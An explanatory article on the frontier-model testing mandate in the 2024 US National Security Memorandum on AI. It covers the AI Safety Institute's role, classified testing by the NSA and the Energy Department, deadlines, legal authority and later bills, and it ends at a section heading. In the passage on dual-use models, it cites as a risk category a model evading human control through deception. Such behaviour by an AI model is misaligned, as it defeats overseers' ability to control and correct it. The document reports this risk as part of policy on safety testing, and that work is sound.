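# The US AI Safety Institute's Frontier Model Testing Mandate in the 2024 National Security Memorandum

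## The memorandum, the institute and the reasons for testing models before release

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), numbered NSM-25. It was the first national security memorandum on artificial intelligence (AI), as McKenzie noted in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* (2024). Much of the document covers how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI, and under what safeguards. In Section 3.3, Biden told federal agencies to test the most capable commercial AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to do some of that testing before the developers released the models. The AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department unit then less than a year old, was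 to lead the unclassified testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and others were to build classified tests.

### What a national security memorandum can do

A national security memorandum is a written order from the president to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders, but presidents since George Washington have issued them because they considered them necessary to run the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) explains that the name changes with the president. George W. Bush signed National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directives, and Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memoranda. The name has no legal effect. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000),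 an opinion for the president's counsel, concludes that a directive has the same force as an executive order and stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office, until a successor acts. Galvin's *Overlooked Orders* (2024) reviewed the available national security directives and found that presidents have increasingly used them to shape domestic and economic policy. Section 3.3 of the 2024 memorandum fits that pattern because it directed a standards agency to examine commercial software.

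NSM-25 originated in section 4.8 of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), better known as Executive Order 14110, where Biden gave his staff 270 days to draft a memorandum on AI and national security. The memorandum also has a classified annex. According to the published text, the annex covers subjects including countering adversaries' use of AI. A clause on reporting also refers to tasks assigned in the annex, so the public list of tasks and who had to carry them out may be incomplete.

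Biden addressed the memorandum to 26 officials, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and to no companies. It let him order the Commerce Department to ask a developer for a model, but not order the developer to hand it over, so the White House described both the unclassified and the classified tests as voluntary. A year earlier, in Executive Order 14110, he had required developers to report on their largest models, but he did so under the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence. The closing provisions of NSM-25 weaken the memorandum further. Agencies had to carry it out only as far as the law and their budgets allowed, and nobody gained a right to sue if they did not, which left any missed deadline to be settled between the agency and the White House.

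Most of the memorandum's deadlines fell after Biden left office, as McKenzie pointed out the day after the signing. The earliest deadline for building a testing capability, 120 days after the signing, was 21 February 2025. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But he left the memorandum in force, including its testing tasks, for another sixteen months, until he rescinded it through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

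### The institute

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It does fundamental research, some of which has won Nobel Prizes, and publishes voluntary guidance for companies. Before 2024, its best-known AI product was a framework for managing risk. The Commerce Department announced the creation of the AI Safety Institute within NIST on 1 November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit in Britain, and NIST (2023) began recruiting outside partners for it the next day. The department's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) said the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The institute was to develop testing standards, give researchers places to run tests, and work with its new British counterpart.

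Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped drive Executive Order 14110, became the institute's first director in February 2024, and Elham Tabassi became its chief technology officer. NIST announced both appointments in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Five more people joined the leadership in April. Among them was Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, whose job was to design and conduct tests of frontier models for capabilities of national security concern, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano had run a research team at OpenAI and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He had also started an initiative to test companies' models from outside, which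 later became part of the evaluation group METR. The other four were Mara Campbell for operations, Adam Russell for strategy, Rob Reich for relations with civil society and Mark Latonero for international work.

Speaking at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on 31 July 2024, Kelly said that the institute tests models, writes guidance and does research, that each activity informs the others, and that the institute is not a regulator (transcript in CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security, a different part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the reporting that Executive Order 14110 required of companies.

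The US institute was small for the job. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists its budget as $10 million for 2024/25, while the CSIS interviewer put the British institute's at about £50 million ($65 million) a year. Still, the US institute had started work before Biden signed NSM-25. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reports that by the end of October 2024 the institute had a consortium of about 280 outside members, had agreements with two leading developers, and had completed one test of a new model before its release.

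The memorandum gave the institute more standing by making it the government's main point of contact for developers on voluntary testing. A senior official quoted in CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* called it "a formal charter". That description was generous, since the next president could revise the charter. Three days before the signing, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies had asked Congress to authorise the institute by law, which suggests that they saw this weakness too.

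### Which models, and what kinds of test

The institute's testing tasks concern frontier AI models. The White House defined a frontier model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", judged by "widely accepted publicly available benchmarks" or by similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare models on the same test. Kelly mentioned two then in common use: GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects.

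That definition sets no fixed threshold. The frontier moves as models improve, and a system that qualified in October 2024 would be far behind it two years later. In Executive Order 14110, the White House had instead required reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Kelly told CSIS that most models on the market had used up to about 10^25 operations, and that the institute would not wait for bigger ones. Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o were smaller models with improved capabilities, and she wanted to track capabilities as well as size.

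NSM-25 uses another term, "dual-use foundation model", for the institute's guidance and for warnings to developers. The term comes from Executive Order 14110. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

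The frontier and dual-use categories overlap but are not identical. A frontier model could have too few parameters to meet the dual-use definition, and a large model could remain dangerous long after better ones had overtaken it.

Pre-deployment testing happens before a model is released to the public, and post-deployment testing happens after. The institute's 2024 agreements provided for access at both stages, according to *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) by the law firm Covington. Testing after release is also useful because developers keep changing their models and the public tries things that no tester thought of.

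Besides benchmarks, testers rely on red-teaming, which Executive Order 14110 defines as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Red-teamers usually play the attacker and might spend days coaxing a model into a harmful answer that it refused at first. A benchmark gives a score that testers can compare across models, but it covers only what its designers included. A red team can find flaws that nobody expected, but finding none may only mean that the team lacked time or skill.

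Either method can be classified or unclassified. Classified work draws on information that the government keeps secret, so only people with security clearances can do it, on approved premises and computers, and they normally don't publish their methods or results. Nuclear weapons information is controlled more strictly. The Atomic Energy Act classes it as Restricted Data, which is secret no matter who produces it.

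### Why look before release

A developer that learns of a dangerous ability before release can still add safeguards, delay the model or withhold it. Biden therefore told the institute to give its feedback to developers and the national security adviser before deployment. Timing matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) and nobody can recall the copies. In Executive Order 14110, the White House had already named the removal of safeguards from such models as a substantial security risk.

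These reasons for testing do not require the government to do it. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly at CSIS, said that companies already want safe products because customers prefer them, and asked why the work should not be left to industry and universities. Kelly accepted that the incentive was real, but said that protecting national security and public safety is a core function of government, and that the government has specialists nobody else can offer, in cyber operations at the defence and intelligence agencies and in biological risk at the health, energy and homeland security departments. She added that laboratories, research institutions and nonprofits were each producing their own standards and that somebody had to supply a common one.

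Another argument for government testing is that a company's own report covers only what the company looked for and found. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report the results of their red-team tests, and the Commerce Department confirmed that it had received such results. But until NIST published guidance, the companies largely decided what to test and how. Officials with access to the model can investigate other questions, repeat a test under different conditions, or run the same test on a competitor's model. They can also alter the model. NSM-25 directed the Energy Department to test models as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Testing a fine-tuned model gives some idea of what a determined adversary could get out of it.

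Another argument for government testing is independence. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) argued that government institutes are free of the financial self-interest that makes people doubt companies' own safety work. They do lack that financial interest, but an institute that can see models only with developers' permission has its own reason to stay on good terms with them. CSIS compared the institutes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose crash tests turned safety into a selling point for cars. The comparison better describes what the institutes might become than what they are. The highway agency is a regulator with legal authority to order recalls, and its star ratings rest on established measurements. CSIS itself noted that experts had not yet agreed on what counts as a frontier model or on the steps involved in testing one.

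The strongest reason for the government to take part in testing is that some tests require secret information. If a model gives a detailed answer about the design of a nuclear weapon, the developer's staff normally cannot tell whether it is right, because the correct answer is Restricted Data. A specialist with clearance at a weapons laboratory can check it. Even the questions may need protection, since a list of the steps that experts consider hardest would help someone trying to build a weapon. The White House therefore instructed that the Energy Department's facilities be able to run tests with Restricted Data and with classified information about threats, which lets testers concentrate on what real adversaries are attempting. For chemical and biological weapons, Biden also required the planners to make sure that nobody could mistake the evaluations for work on offensive weapons.

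When test results are classified, outside scientists cannot check them, and a company may receive a warning without the evidence it needs to judge how serious the problem is.

### Timeline

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **1 November 2023:** The Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute.
- **24 October 2024:** Biden signs NSM-25.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
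- **2–5 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and three days later rescinds NSM-25.
- **October 2026:** The institute, since June 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its name as of December 2026.

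## Who was to test what, and by when

Section 3.3 of the memorandum has nine subsections. Subsections (a) and (b) set out the policy that the United States needs ways to test AI to benefit from the technology and keep its lead. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a more practical reason on the day of the signing, in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). He argued that agencies put off using systems they do not trust, so safety standards would speed up adoption, just as early railway standards had let trains run faster. Subsections (c) to (g) contain the testing tasks. Subsections (h) and (i) cover research and the protection of government secrets, and set no deadlines.

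### The institute's tasks

In subsection (c), the White House named the institute the government's "primary" point of contact for voluntary testing, both before and after release. Other agencies could still talk to developers, but a company that wanted to offer a model for testing now had an obvious office to contact. The institute kept this role after it was renamed CAISI. NIST described it as industry's primary point of contact when announcing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

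The institute was to build a lasting capability to lead unclassified tests of AI models before their release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, "system autonomy" (a model's ability to act without a person directing it) and other risks as appropriate. The Energy Department would lead testing for nuclear risk.

Subsection (c) also mentions risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, such as loss of privacy, discrimination and limits on free expression. The institute's tests were to address these risks "as appropriate", with no deadline. Geoffrey Gertz, writing for the think tank CNAS (2024), welcomed the inclusion of these risks but noted that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. A tester looking for privacy violations would therefore have had no general legal standard to test against.

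Subsection (e) turns the institute's role into five tasks. It had to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, looking for the ability to:

- help with offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the building and deployment of other models that can do these things.

The last item covers a model that is not very dangerous itself but could build one that is. The institute could add other risks to the list.

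The institute also had to write guidance for developers of dual-use foundation models on measuring dangerous capabilities, dealing with societal risks such as harassment and impersonation, preventing misuse, checking that safeguards work, and managing risk from before development through release. It also had to develop or recommend benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Caleb Withers of CNAS thought this broad remit was useful because the models of 2024 struggled to pursue a goal over long periods. He argued that progress on this weakness could make models far more capable at hacking, weapons research and military engineering all at once.

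The institute's remaining two tasks both involved reporting results. If any agency found that a dual-use model could significantly harm public safety, the institute was to be the main channel for telling the developer. It was also to report to the president once a year on what the tests had found, whether the problems needed fixing, whether the fixes worked, and whether the test methods were good enough.

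### Testing for government buyers

Subsection (d) limited the institute's role in government purchasing. Any agency could test a model it was thinking of buying, even before the developer released it. The agency that wanted to use a model, not the institute, was responsible for judging whether it suited a national security use, under a companion framework on governance and risk. For high-impact uses, according to Covington, the framework required agencies to assess the risks and the quality of the data, test performance in realistic conditions, and obtain an independent evaluation.

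The institute's tests were meant to show what a malicious user could do with a model, or what the model might do on its own. An intelligence agency that wants software to summarise foreign news needs to test how often the summaries are wrong. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

Companies might not distinguish the institute's tests from those of government buyers. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned in CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* that vendors might complain to the institute after a government buyer dropped their products. He recommended that the institute explain publicly which tests were its own and which were the buyers'.

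### Who would run the classified tests

Subsections (f) and (g) divide the classified work by subject. The NSA's AI Security Center was to test for cyber threats, and the Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, was to test for nuclear and radiological risks. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) For chemical and biological threats, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the institute were to write a joint plan.

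Biden explained this split only by referring to "appropriate areas of expertise", but the reasons are fairly clear. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems, so its staff know how skilled attackers work. Withers added a technical reason for classified tests. Good data on a specific task can make a model much better at it, and governments hold much of the relevant data on national security, so a test without such data could underestimate what a foreign government might get out of the same model.

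The case for the Energy Department was even stronger, because it already had the weapons specialists and the facilities for Restricted Data. Its seventeen national laboratories also operated four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, according to its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Commerce Department. Nuclear risk was the only subject on which one agency led both the classified and the unclassified tests.

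That agreement, which officials of the two departments signed in July and August 2024, had already settled much of the division of labour. The Energy Department would lead all nuclear and radiological evaluations and also perform chemical and biological ones. The Commerce Department would lead unclassified evaluations of other threats and negotiate with companies for access to models on behalf of both departments. The agreement was not legally binding and transferred no money, but it was to run for five years and did not depend on the memorandum.

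No single agency was responsible for chemical and biological threats because the expertise was spread across several. The Energy Department had laboratories, DHS had information about threats, and the institute led the unclassified tests. The roadmap for classified evaluations had to cover their scale and priority, the protection of secret information, and safeguards so that nobody mistook the evaluations for weapons work. The Energy Department also had to set up a pilot project with facilities for classified tests, but subsection (g) set no deadline for testing a model in those facilities.

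Subsection (g) also contains biosecurity tasks that do not involve testing frontier models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists them, with deadlines of 180 to 540 days. They include software to screen orders for synthetic DNA and guidance on biological research done by computer.

The division of work between agencies was not always clear. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), published the day after the signing, described the department's job as including coordination "across the U.S. government" on chemical, biological and other threats. The memorandum gave the department only a share in the roadmap, alongside DHS and the institute. Shea-Blymyer also found the roles of the institute and the expert agencies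 unclear. In cyber testing, the institute led the unclassified tests and the NSA led the classified ones, but the memorandum does not specify who decides when a question is sensitive enough to move from the institute to the NSA.

### The deadlines

Each period ran from 24 October 2024.

| Due date | Owner | Wording | Task | Subsection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | NSA | "shall develop" | Capability for rapid, systematic classified cyber tests | (f)(ii) |
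| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | Energy Department | "shall seek to develop" | Capability for rapid, systematic nuclear and radiological tests | (f)(iii) |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | Institute | "shall pursue", "subject to private sector cooperation" | Tests of at least two frontier models before release | (e)(i) |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | Institute | "shall issue" | Guidance for developers on testing and managing risks | (e)(ii) |
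| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | Institute | "shall develop or recommend" | Benchmarks or other methods for general capabilities | (e)(iii) |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | Energy Department | "shall use" the capability "to complete" | First nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it | (f)(iii)(A) |
| 22 May 2025 (210 days) | Energy Department, DHS and institute | "shall coordinate to develop" | Roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations | (g)(i)(A) |
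| 21 July 2025 (270 days), then yearly | Institute | "shall submit" | Report to the president on safety assessments | (e)(v) |
| 21 July 2025 (270 days), then yearly | Energy Department | "shall submit" | Report to the president on nuclear and radiological evaluations | (f)(iii)(B) |
| 21 July 2025 (270 days) | Energy Department | "shall establish" | Pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests | (g)(i)(C) |
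| 30 days after each evaluation | All agencies that run or fund AI safety tests | "shall share" | Results to the institute | (f)(i) |
| Whenever an agency finds a serious danger | Institute | "shall serve" | Main channel for warning the developer | (e)(iv) |
| Ongoing | DHS | "shall provide" | Threat information and technical help with chemical and biological evaluations | (g)(i)(B) |
| None | Institute | "shall establish" | Lasting capability to lead unclassified tests before release | (c) |
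| None | Agencies named in (f) | "shall establish" | Lasting capabilities for classified tests | (c) |

CSET counted eight deliverables with deadlines for which the institute was at least partly responsible. The institute was solely responsible for four, and the rest were joint work such as the roadmap.

All the tasks with deadlines in section 3.3 were due after Trump took office on 20 January 2025, 88 days after Biden issued the memorandum. The NSA and the Energy Department then had 32 days left to finish their testing capabilities. Only two deadlines in the published memorandum fell in Biden's term, and both were for setting up committees.

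The deadlines were short for government work but long compared with the pace of AI development. Sullivan said in his speech that an AI application could look fundamentally different six weeks later, and the earliest testing deadline was seventeen weeks away.

Trump created another difficulty by revoking Executive Order 14110 on the first day of his new administration. The memorandum used the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, and the institute's guidance was supposed to build on guidelines written under the order. Officials could still look up the old wording, but the order was no longer in force.

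### What the verbs required

The memorandum said the NSA "shall develop" its capability, so the agency had to be able to run rapid classified cyber tests by 21 February 2025. The Energy Department only had to "seek to develop" its capability, so a serious effort that fell short would have been enough. The White House did not explain the difference, but the department had a long list of things to build, some of which depended on the companies: infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests, automated evaluations, an interface for human red-teamers, and technical and legal arrangements for moving companies' models into its facilities.

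The 22 April deadline was stricter because it required a result. By then, the department had to use the new capability to "complete" its first evaluations. However, the 30-day limit on that work started only when the NNSA received a model at a suitable classification level. If no developer had supplied one and the department had no other suitable model, it could have argued that it had nothing to evaluate.

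The wording for the institute's two tests before release was looser. The institute had to "pursue" them, "subject to private sector cooperation", so asking would have been enough if every developer had refused. Even with willing developers, it is arguable whether the institute had to finish the tests by 22 April or only be trying to do them by then. Once it tested a model, however, it had to share the results with the developer and the national security adviser before deployment. Covington described this task as testing both before and after release, but the clause mentions only testing before release. Testing after release comes under the institute's general role in subsection (c).

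The condition about cooperation reflects Biden's aim of binding the government more than companies. During the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make companies' voluntary safety commitments compulsory. An official replied that discussions with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was mainly about the government's own commitments.

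The tasks worded "issue", "submit" and "establish" are easier to check because each should produce a document or a project. The institute could have met "develop or recommend" just by endorsing benchmarks that others had written. "Coordinate to develop" requires a finished roadmap, but three owners shared the task, so it would be hard to assign blame if no roadmap appeared. All three belonged to the executive branch, so "coordinate" does not imply the limit on White House power that CSIS saw in the same word elsewhere in the memorandum. In the part on building energy infrastructure, CSIS read it as an admission that the White House could persuade but not command, because Congress and the states held much of the authority.

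### Grades of completion

Five grades describe how far each task got before Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026. The proof required for each task depends on the memorandum's verb. Evidence of a real attempt is enough for a task to "seek to develop" something, but a task to "issue" something requires a published document.

- Done on time: a dated public record shows that the agency did what the wording required by the deadline. The record can be the product itself, an official statement or a developer's account of a test.
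- Done late: the same kind of record exists, but it shows completion after the deadline and before the rescission.
- Partly done: the record shows some of the required work but not all of it, such as a draft without a final version.
- No public evidence: no public record shows either that the agency did the work or that it abandoned it.
- Overtaken by a change of policy: a dated public decision withdrew or replaced the task before the agency completed it. Silence from the agency is not enough.

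Much of the work was meant to stay inside the government, so a lack of public evidence does not show that the agencies failed. The institute's and the Energy Department's yearly reports went to the president through the national security adviser, and the memorandum did not require anyone to publish them. The same was true of the reports required by section 6, which would have been the best evidence. In them, the Commerce, Energy and Defense departments, among others, had to account in detail for all their tasks by 21 July 2025 and every year for at least five years. The NSA's account was to go into the reports of the Defense Department and the director of national intelligence. Section 6 did not require a report from DHS, although DHS shared responsibility for the roadmap.

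For classified capabilities, the only available evidence may be an official statement, which can show that an agency has a test but not whether the test is good.

The rescission is an excuse for very little unfinished work, because almost all of it was due before Trump acted. The last deadline in section 3.3, for guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer, was 17 April 2026, seven weeks before the rescission. The main exceptions are the second yearly reports to the president, which were not due until July 2026 if the first ones arrived on their deadline.

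## What legal authority the institute had

No law gave the institute the power to demand a model from a company. It could test private models because Congress had given NIST broad research functions, the president had told the Commerce Department to use those functions for testing, and some companies had agreed to provide access. The memorandum directed officials to carry out particular work within NIST's statutory limits, but only the agreements bound the companies.

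### The statutes behind NIST's work

Congress set out NIST's general functions in 15 U.S.C. 272, which authorises the agency to maintain the national standards of measurement, develop methods for testing equipment and systems, cooperate with industry and enter into research agreements. Much of that language is older than modern AI, but "systems" is a broad word. NIST had tested companies' face recognition software, also submitted voluntarily, for about two decades before the institute existed.

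The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of that year's defence bill, added provisions on AI that are now section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. The section requires NIST to advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI, including ways to test for bias. It allows NIST's director to support research and voluntary standards on safety and robustness, resistance to attack, auditing and benchmarks, which closely match the institute's work. The director may also sign contracts and cooperative research agreements. In 2022, Congress allowed the director to set up testbeds, including ones for studying what makes AI systems fail or leaves them open to attack.

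These provisions support testing a model with its owner's consent, but they do not oblige an owner to consent. Congress used the word "voluntary" for the standards, risk framework and data-sharing arrangements it wanted NIST to promote. It has given NIST stronger powers elsewhere. The National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of the World Trade Center, lets NIST enter the site of a building disaster and subpoena evidence.

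Neither section 272 nor section 278h-1 names the AI Safety Institute. In section 278h-1, "the Institute" means NIST itself, and the research "institutes" that the director may support belong to a separate programme. The *Artificial intelligence* section in title 42 of the U.S. Code requires the director to continue the work authorised in 2020, but it does not mention the AI Safety Institute either. Section 278h-1 authorised $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, the last year listed, but Congress still has to appropriate any money it authorises.

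No statute established the institute. A commerce secretary had created it by administrative decision, so a later one could rename, shrink or close it in the same way. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it in June 2025 without needing a vote in Congress.

### Why the memorandum could not compel a company

A president can tell the Commerce Department which of its lawful functions to prioritise and which office should deal with developers. That power was enough for Biden to make the institute the government's main contact for testing. But a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to order a private company to hand over its property. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), after President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In section 3.3 of the memorandum, Biden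 cited no law that would have let him compel testing.

Some agencies build biological and chemical models and release them to the public. In a minor provision, the White House told these agencies to follow the institute's safety guidance "as appropriate and feasible", but companies that built the same kind of model could ignore it.

The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 had a firmer basis, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from industry and makes wilful refusal a crime. Under section 4.2 of the order, companies developing dual-use foundation models had to report their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and their red-team results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

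This reporting requirement did not oblige companies to let the institute test their models, but officials would have learned from the reports which models were coming and which ones to ask to test.

Trump ended the duty on 20 January 2025 by revoking the order through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service records. The bureau had not finalised its rule. Three days later, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order. He did not change the Defense Production Act, but no presidential instruction to use it for AI reports remained. No court had ruled on whether the Act allowed the government to require regular reports on commercial AI models.

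### What an agreement could provide

The cooperative research and development agreement, which Congress created in 1986, is a standard contract for joint work between federal laboratories and companies. Under section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code, each side may contribute staff, services, equipment and intellectual property to a specified research project. The company may also contribute money, but the government may not pay the company.

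Model testing fits this arrangement fairly well. The developer provides access to its model and some of its engineers' time, and the institute provides testers. But other parts of the law show that Congress was thinking of inventions and manufacturing. Laboratory directors must give preference to businesses located in the United States that agree to manufacture the resulting products substantially there. The company normally keeps the rights to anything its own employees invent and gives the government a free licence to use it. An agency head who reserves the right to reject or change an agreement has 30 days to do so, which could be a long wait for a developer about to release a model.

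NIST did not have to use a cooperative research and development agreement under section 3710a. Section 278h-1 allows other kinds of contracts, and Congress specified that section 3710a does not reduce any agency's existing powers.

The institute's rights over an unreleased model depended on its agreements with developers, such as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. If a developer refused to supply a version without safeguards, or wanted the model back before the testers had finished, the institute had no statutory power to compel the developer to cooperate. It needed less permission for models that were already public. It could download an open-weight model, or use a commercial one on the same terms as other customers.

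### What protected a company's secrets

A developer that gives the government an unreleased model risks exposing valuable trade secrets. Trade secret law protects valuable business information for as long as the owner keeps it secret, and sharing it in confidence does not normally end that protection. The Trade Secrets Act, a separate criminal statute, applies to federal employees who disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. They can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their jobs.

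The public can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person". In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer's unpublished technical details should meet that test if the institute has promised to protect them.

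It is less clear that Exemption 4 covers the institute's own findings, such as a score for how well a model writes malicious code, because the company did not supply them. Congress addressed this problem in section 3710a, but only for cooperative research agreements. The section forbids disclosing the partner company's own secrets. It also lets the laboratory's director protect results for up to five years, including from public records requests, if they would count as secrets had the company supplied them.

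The agency can allow up to 30 years in total, but only for information that could reasonably need that long to reach the market. Congress gave nuclear technology as an example. This reasoning suits a new reactor part better than a finding that a model can help someone make a pathogen, because nobody intends to sell the finding. To keep it secret for longer, officials would probably have to classify it or find another exemption. A company that signed a different kind of contract would have to rely on Exemption 4, the Trade Secrets Act and the wording of the contract itself.

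None of these laws prevents data theft. The Congressional Research Service warned, in writing about the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409, that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

### Attempts to put the institute into law

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2024 with two colleagues. The bill would have authorised the AI Safety Institute by name, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz, resisted, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican,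 sponsored the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have set up a centre at NIST with a similar role but a different name. The House Science Committee approved it in September 2024. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The four senators tried again on 26 February 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026), this time proposing to authorise the institute as CAISI. The Office of Sen. Todd Young (2026) now presented the bill as reflecting Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired.

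On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then released a much larger proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They wanted comments before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the 269-page draft borrowed text from the Future of AI Innovation Act to put CAISI into law.

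Section 102 of the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have required the commerce secretary to establish CAISI within 60 days and appoint its director within three months after that. It would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times the institute's 2024/25 budget. To attract technical experts, CAISI could have paid them as much as the vice president earns.

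The same section would have required CAISI to evaluate American and foreign AI systems, but it would not have required developers to hand over their models. It would have given voluntarily shared information stronger protection than section 3710a does. CAISI could not have published the information without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could have used it to regulate the company's related activities.

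Other sections would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish their safety frameworks and hire private auditors licensed by CAISI. The institute would therefore have gained power over the auditors, but it would still have needed permission to test the models.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists no role for the institute. Most of the new powers would go to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private assessors. The largest developers, companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would have to let those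 assessors see unredacted records at any time.

The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No version of the institute has had a power like this. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. A developer that disobeyed could face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

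State law has been an obstacle to these proposals. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, and Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act would block a narrower set of state rules, on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

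None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### The arguments for and against a statute

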